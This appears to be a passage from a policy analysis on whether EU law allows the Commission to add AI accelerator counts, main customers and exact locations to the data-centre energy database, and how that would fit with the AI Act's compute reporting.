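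A better arrangement would have large customers report directly to the database under the building's identifier. The landlord would report how much power each of them rents, which it needs to know for billing, and officials could compare this with the machines the customer declares. The landlord would not see the chip details. Small customers could still use the anonymous system. Operators can estimate the last 10% of server capacity, but they should not be allowed to do the same for accelerators, because that 10% could include a separate cluster.

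National Law Review already advises operators to review their arrangements for customer data before the new labels arrive. An AI register would require more extensive changes, especially to contracts with confidentiality clauses.

### The 20 MW site before and after

The example below uses hypothetical figures and leaves out several energy and cooling fields that would stay the same. Its "before" column follows the 2024 Regulation.

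| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre identifier | XX-0042-003 | XX-0042-003 |
| Campus identifier | None | XX-C017 |
| Operator | Landlord's name and contact details | The same, plus a 24-hour telephone number |
| Location | Municipality code | Street address and coordinates |
| Type | Colocation, one structure | Colocation, one structure |
| Installed IT power | 20,000 kW | 20,000 kW |
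| IT energy | 140 GWh | 140 GWh |
| Total energy | 168 GWh | 168 GWh |
| Server capacity | 336,000 for all servers | 208,000 for ordinary servers only |
| Accelerators | None reported | 12,800, H100 type |
| Total peak speed | None reported | 1.28 × 10^19 operations per second |
| Largest linked group | None reported | 12,000 accelerators, all in this building |
| Main use | None reported | Training, about 70% of accelerator time |
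| Main customer | None reported | AI developer's name and company number, 90% of IT power |

With the second entry, an official could check the developer's statements against the site. At 40% of peak speed, the group of 12,000 accelerators could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the developer said it had trained a model on this group alone in six months, using 3 × 10^26 operations, the official would know that it had either used other hardware or given a wrong figure.

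## Whether EU law allows the extension, and the case for and against it

The Commission could probably add accelerators to the database without a new law, as long as it collected the figures to measure how efficiently data centres compute. It probably could not add the main customer's name in the same way, because that has little to do with sustainability. Parliament and Council could require both by passing a law, but that usually takes years.

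### Adding fields under the Energy Efficiency Directive

The Commission's power comes from Article 33(3) of the EED. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), describes it as a power to adopt delegated acts to set up a common EU scheme for rating the sustainability of data centres. The article also covers the indicators and the methods for measuring them. It allows more than one act, and the full title of the 2024 Regulation describes that regulation as the "first phase" of the scheme, so the Commission can add indicators later. The difficulty is whether data on accelerators count as information about sustainability.

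Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits how broadly the Commission can interpret that word. Parliament and Council must define the aims, content and scope of any power they delegate, and must make the essential choices themselves. The Commission may only supplement or amend non-essential elements.

The EU's General Court enforced this limit in 2018, when it annulled the Commission's energy-label rules for vacuum cleaners after a challenge by the manufacturer Dyson. The directive behind those rules required labels to reflect energy consumption during use, but the Commission had chosen a test with an empty dust container.

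There is a good case that accelerator hardware falls within the power. Annex VII of the EED, which lists what data centres must publish, already includes data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed. EUDCA's summary of the 2024 Regulation lists information on computing equipment as one of four types of data that operators report. Efficiency is also hard to judge without hardware data, because PUE measures the efficiency of the building, not of the machines.

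The case is weaker for fields that describe the machines' users. The table applies the test to the seven fields proposed in the previous section. No court has ruled on any of them, so the last column is a matter of judgement.

| Field | Possible link to sustainability | Within Article 33(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator model and count | Needed to compare computing with energy use | Probably |
| Total peak speed | Measures potential computing output | Probably |
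| Largest linked group | Large training runs can make grid load swing | Doubtful |
| Main use | Training may be easier to postpone than answering users | Doubtful |
| Main customer | Almost none | Probably not |
| Exact location | Affects water stress and the reuse of heat | Probably |
| Campus identifier | Shows the combined demand on the local grid | Probably |

The 2026 Regulation gives some support for the location field. Operators will have to declare how their water use relates to water stress in their area, according to InfoCom, and a precise location would help officials check those declarations.

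The Commission's reasons for adding a field also matter, because EU courts can annul an act if an institution used a power for a purpose other than the one lawmakers gave it for. An accelerator count would be fairly safe from annulment if the Commission used it to calculate energy efficiency. If the Commission stated in its explanatory memorandum that the main aim was to find AI training sites, an operator would have a much better chance of getting the same field annulled.

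### What the 2028 review could change

The 2026 Regulation requires the Commission to review the rating scheme by 31 December 2028 and then every three years, according to Mondaq. Under the July draft, the review could consider indicators for computing equipment and partial certification or auditing of the reported data, according to Linklaters. Both would help a register. The March draft introduced its list of review topics with the words "among others", so the Commission could probably consider other changes.

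The review wouldn't give the Commission any new powers. If it led to a revision, the Commission would have to adopt another delegated act under Article 33(3), and a requirement to report the main customer's name would be as hard to justify as before.

Still, an efficiency indicator could reveal more than its name suggests. Suppose the Commission introduced this one:

computing efficiency = total peak speed of accelerators ÷ installed IT power

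The 20 MW example site, with its 12,800 accelerators, has a peak speed of 1.28 × 10^19 operations per second. Dividing that by 20,000 kW gives 6.4 × 10^14 operations per second per kW. Officials could multiply this indicator by the installed power, which they already have, to recover the peak speed. To check the indicator, an auditor would need to see an inventory of the machines.

The European Commission may not want to extend the database this far. Its March draft would let colocation operators keep reporting server and storage figures for only part of a site. The draft also lists simplification among the aims of future reviews, so the Commission could remove equipment fields instead of adding them.

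The last revision took about six months from the March draft to adoption. At that pace, if the Commission published a favourable review and a draft act at the end of 2028, it could adopt the act by mid-2029, and operators would first report the new figures by 15 May 2030.

### Minimum standards

The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027. According to the European Commission, its consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and a supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026. The study will therefore end well after the proposal is due, though its results could still influence the negotiations.

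Parliament and Council could amend the EED itself to define what AI data the database should hold and who may use them. Article 290 would not limit the amendment's content, because it would be a legislative act.

The consultation questionnaire lists indicators such as PUE, WUE, heat reuse, and renewable and low-emission energy, Mondaq reports. It also asks whether the standards should apply to existing data centres or only new ones. None of the listed indicators measures computing, but respondents could suggest a minimum standard for the efficiency of servers and accelerators, which would require hardware data.

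AI oversight would also fit awkwardly in a law whose main aim is to save energy. The EU must base each law on the treaty article that matches its main aim. The EED is based on the energy article, while the AI Act is based mainly on the internal market article. Lawmakers can combine the two if a law has two equally important aims. Still, an accelerator count for efficiency purposes would be easier to defend in an energy law than inspections of AI developers.

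The Energy Efficiency Directive took 26 months from the Commission's proposal to adoption. At the same pace, a proposal made in June 2027 would be adopted in August 2029, and operators would then need time to prepare.

### A separate law on AI or cloud capacity

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). Parliament has a draft report from 11 November but no final position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026).

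The proposal is meant to expand computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign providers. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. The two MEPs in charge of the draft report want the rules to be interpreted more centrally, attention to sustainability targets and wider coverage of critical private services, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Officials would not learn from these changes where large groups of accelerators are.

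The act would still be a better basis for a register than an energy law is. The proposal's impact assessment found that the EU lacks computing capacity. Lawmakers could not tell from gigawatts alone whether that has changed, so they could reasonably ask for the number and type of accelerators.

The EU could also link reporting to benefits. The MEPs want simpler permits and special zones where developers can build data centres faster. The EU could require operators to complete the AI fields in return for using such a zone. This would be easier to introduce than a general duty, but it would miss existing data centres and developers who don't need the help.

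The EU might not need a new law to set conditions for publicly funded sites. In July 2026 it opened a call for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for AI, which should raise €20 billion from public and private sources, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The funding bodies could probably use their grant agreements to require sites to report accelerator counts and main uses and to allow inspections.

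### Whether the AI Office may use the entries now

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission. Article 5(4) of the 2024 Regulation gives "the Commission" access to every entry, without limiting this to the energy department. Read on its own, this provision allows the AI Office to see the entries. The duty of confidentiality in Article 5(5) doesn't clearly prevent this, because officials who share an entry with another department are not disclosing it to the public.

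The purpose of the data is a more serious obstacle. In the recitals, the European Commission mentions "planning and decision making", which could include AI policy, but its examples all concern energy, heat, cooling or water. Operators could argue that they supplied the figures only for those purposes.

Article 5(6), which allows the reuse of aggregated data for European statistics, could support either side. If even totals need explicit permission for a second use, the AI Office presumably can't use individual entries freely. But the paragraph may exist only to connect the database with the EU's rules on statistics, and the Regulation doesn't expressly prohibit other uses.

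The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case about an inspection of a chemical company. It held that the Commission could not use what it found in the inspection for other purposes, but could open a new inquiry to check information it had come across by chance. That ruling relied on an express limit on use, which the 2024 Regulation lacks. If a court nevertheless took the same approach here, the AI Office could treat a database entry as a reason to ask questions but not as evidence for a fine.

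The legal risk therefore depends on what the AI Office wants to do. Using a list of sites above 10 MW to estimate the EU's capacity for AI would be fairly safe, but using one landlord's figures to accuse a customer of understating its training compute would be much riskier. National AI authorities face the same uncertainty, because Article 5(3) gives access to "Member States" without specifying which officials.

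Lawmakers could settle the matter by stating which authorities may use the entries and for what purpose. Until then, the AI Office's safest course would be to ask the developer for the information under the AI Act.

### What the AI Act already obtains

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. Large runs require planning, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as having systemic risk.

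Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but it does not have to name the data centres. The AI Office can ask for further information and evaluate models itself. Developers must also protect the physical infrastructure of these models, so the AI Office would have a good reason to ask where a model is kept.

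A list of models and a list of facilities would overlap only partly:

| Case | List of models | Register of EU facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained in the United States and sold in the EU | Included | Not included |
| Model trained in the EU only for the developer's own use | Possibly missing | Site included |
| EU cluster that only answers users' requests | Not included | Included |
| EU cluster that is ready but has not started training | Not included | Included |

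The second case is uncertain because most of the duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and internal use counts as doing so only in some circumstances.

Officials could still use one set of data to check the other. Suppose a developer's documents describe a run of 10^26 operations that took 100 days and used 97,000 MWh of IT energy. The average load was about 40 MW, so officials could rule out any site too small to supply that, unless several sites shared the run. The run could also have taken place outside the EU.

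A small addition to the AI Act's documentation would make this comparison much easier. Developers could give the ReferenceID of each EU data centre they used, and the country and operator of any site elsewhere. Under the AI Act, the Commission can update the list of required documents by delegated act to keep up with technological developments. Lawyers could dispute whether that power covers data-centre identifiers, but these identifiers are closer to the AI Act's purpose than customers' names are to the EED's.

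It would also put the duty on the developer, who knows where the training happened, rather than on a landlord who may not know. But it would cover only developers already subject to the AI Act.

### Objections to a wider register

Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE argued against publishing figures on individual sites, citing security. Even a confidential register would carry a greater risk if it held addresses, chip counts and customers' names, because one leak could give thieves or saboteurs a list of the most valuable targets.

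The EU already accepts some of this risk. Under NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, the agency ENISA keeps a register of cloud and data-centre companies with their addresses and contact details. Large sites are also visible from above, and their labels will probably name them from 2027. Chip counts and customers' names are more sensitive, so the Commission should keep them in a separate system with fewer users. That would reduce the damage if the energy data leaked, but it would not protect against a dishonest official with access to both systems.

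A government could also object that the EU has no right to list sites that matter to national security. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and another treaty provision lets them withhold information if disclosure would harm their essential security interests. But in its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a state can't avoid EU law simply by saying that a measure protects national security. A register of commercial clusters should therefore be possible.

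The defence exemption would keep military sites out of the database. In the March draft, the exemption applies even if a data centre is in a different member state from the one it serves, as the law firm Philip Lee (2026) notes. A Dutch defence cluster in Belgium, for example, would not have to appear. Lawmakers could narrow the exemption, but governments are unlikely to accept compulsory reporting of purely military AI training.

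In Lupa.cz's *Ledničky, pračky a teď i datacentra*, Jan Kavalírek of the Czech Confederation of Industry wants the new labels to use data that operators already report, so that duplicate forms don't make projects more expensive. Anna Tůmová of České Radiokomunikace expects the rating rules to have no significant effect beyond some administrative work. Her company is building one of the country's largest data centres and hopes to turn it into an AI gigafactory.

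Both were talking about the energy label, and an AI register would require more. Even so, reporting would cost little compared with the hardware. At roughly €25,000 each, the accelerators at the example site cost €320 million. A full-time employee paid €100,000 a year to handle the reports would add about 0.03% to that each year. Kavalírek's concern about duplication is easier to address, since operators could use their existing accounts and identifiers for the new fields.

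Wider use of the database could also make operators less willing to report energy and water. DLA Piper notes that confidentiality and commercial sensitivity have already caused problems for the reporting scheme. Some operators might prefer a late report or a small fine to giving an AI regulator a reason to visit. Many sites failed to report in the first round, so this risk is a good reason not to let the AI Office quietly start using the existing entries.

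A separate form with its own legal basis would reduce that risk. Operators would know from the start which figures were for AI oversight, and a dispute over accelerator counts would not have to delay the energy report. Higher fines would help too.

Developers might respond by building elsewhere. Kavalírek argues that Europe needs to add computing capacity quickly and should keep its rules simple so they don't hold back investment. A company seems unlikely to choose where to put a large data centre because of a yearly inventory, since electricity prices, permits and grid connections involve far more money and delay. Sixty days' notice and possible inspections might matter more to a developer in a hurry. The AI Act would still apply to a developer that moved abroad if it wanted to sell the model in Europe.

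A harder objection to answer is that little frontier training takes place in the EU. American companies dominate the field and do most of their largest training runs in the United States, so an official who wanted to know about the most capable models would learn more from the AI Act's notifications than from the database.

The EU has sites that could train large models. JUPITER, a research supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips similar to the H100. If they performed like the illustrative accelerators, they could complete 10^25 operations in about 12 days. The planned gigafactories would each have around 100,000 advanced chips. Even with the older illustrative accelerators, a site of that size could complete 5 × 10^26 operations in about 145 days.

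But officials already know about JUPITER and would know about every gigafactory that receives public money. They could ask those operators for reports without building an EU-wide register. A register would be more useful for privately financed clusters, especially those in rented halls, and nobody has published a reliable count of these in the EU.
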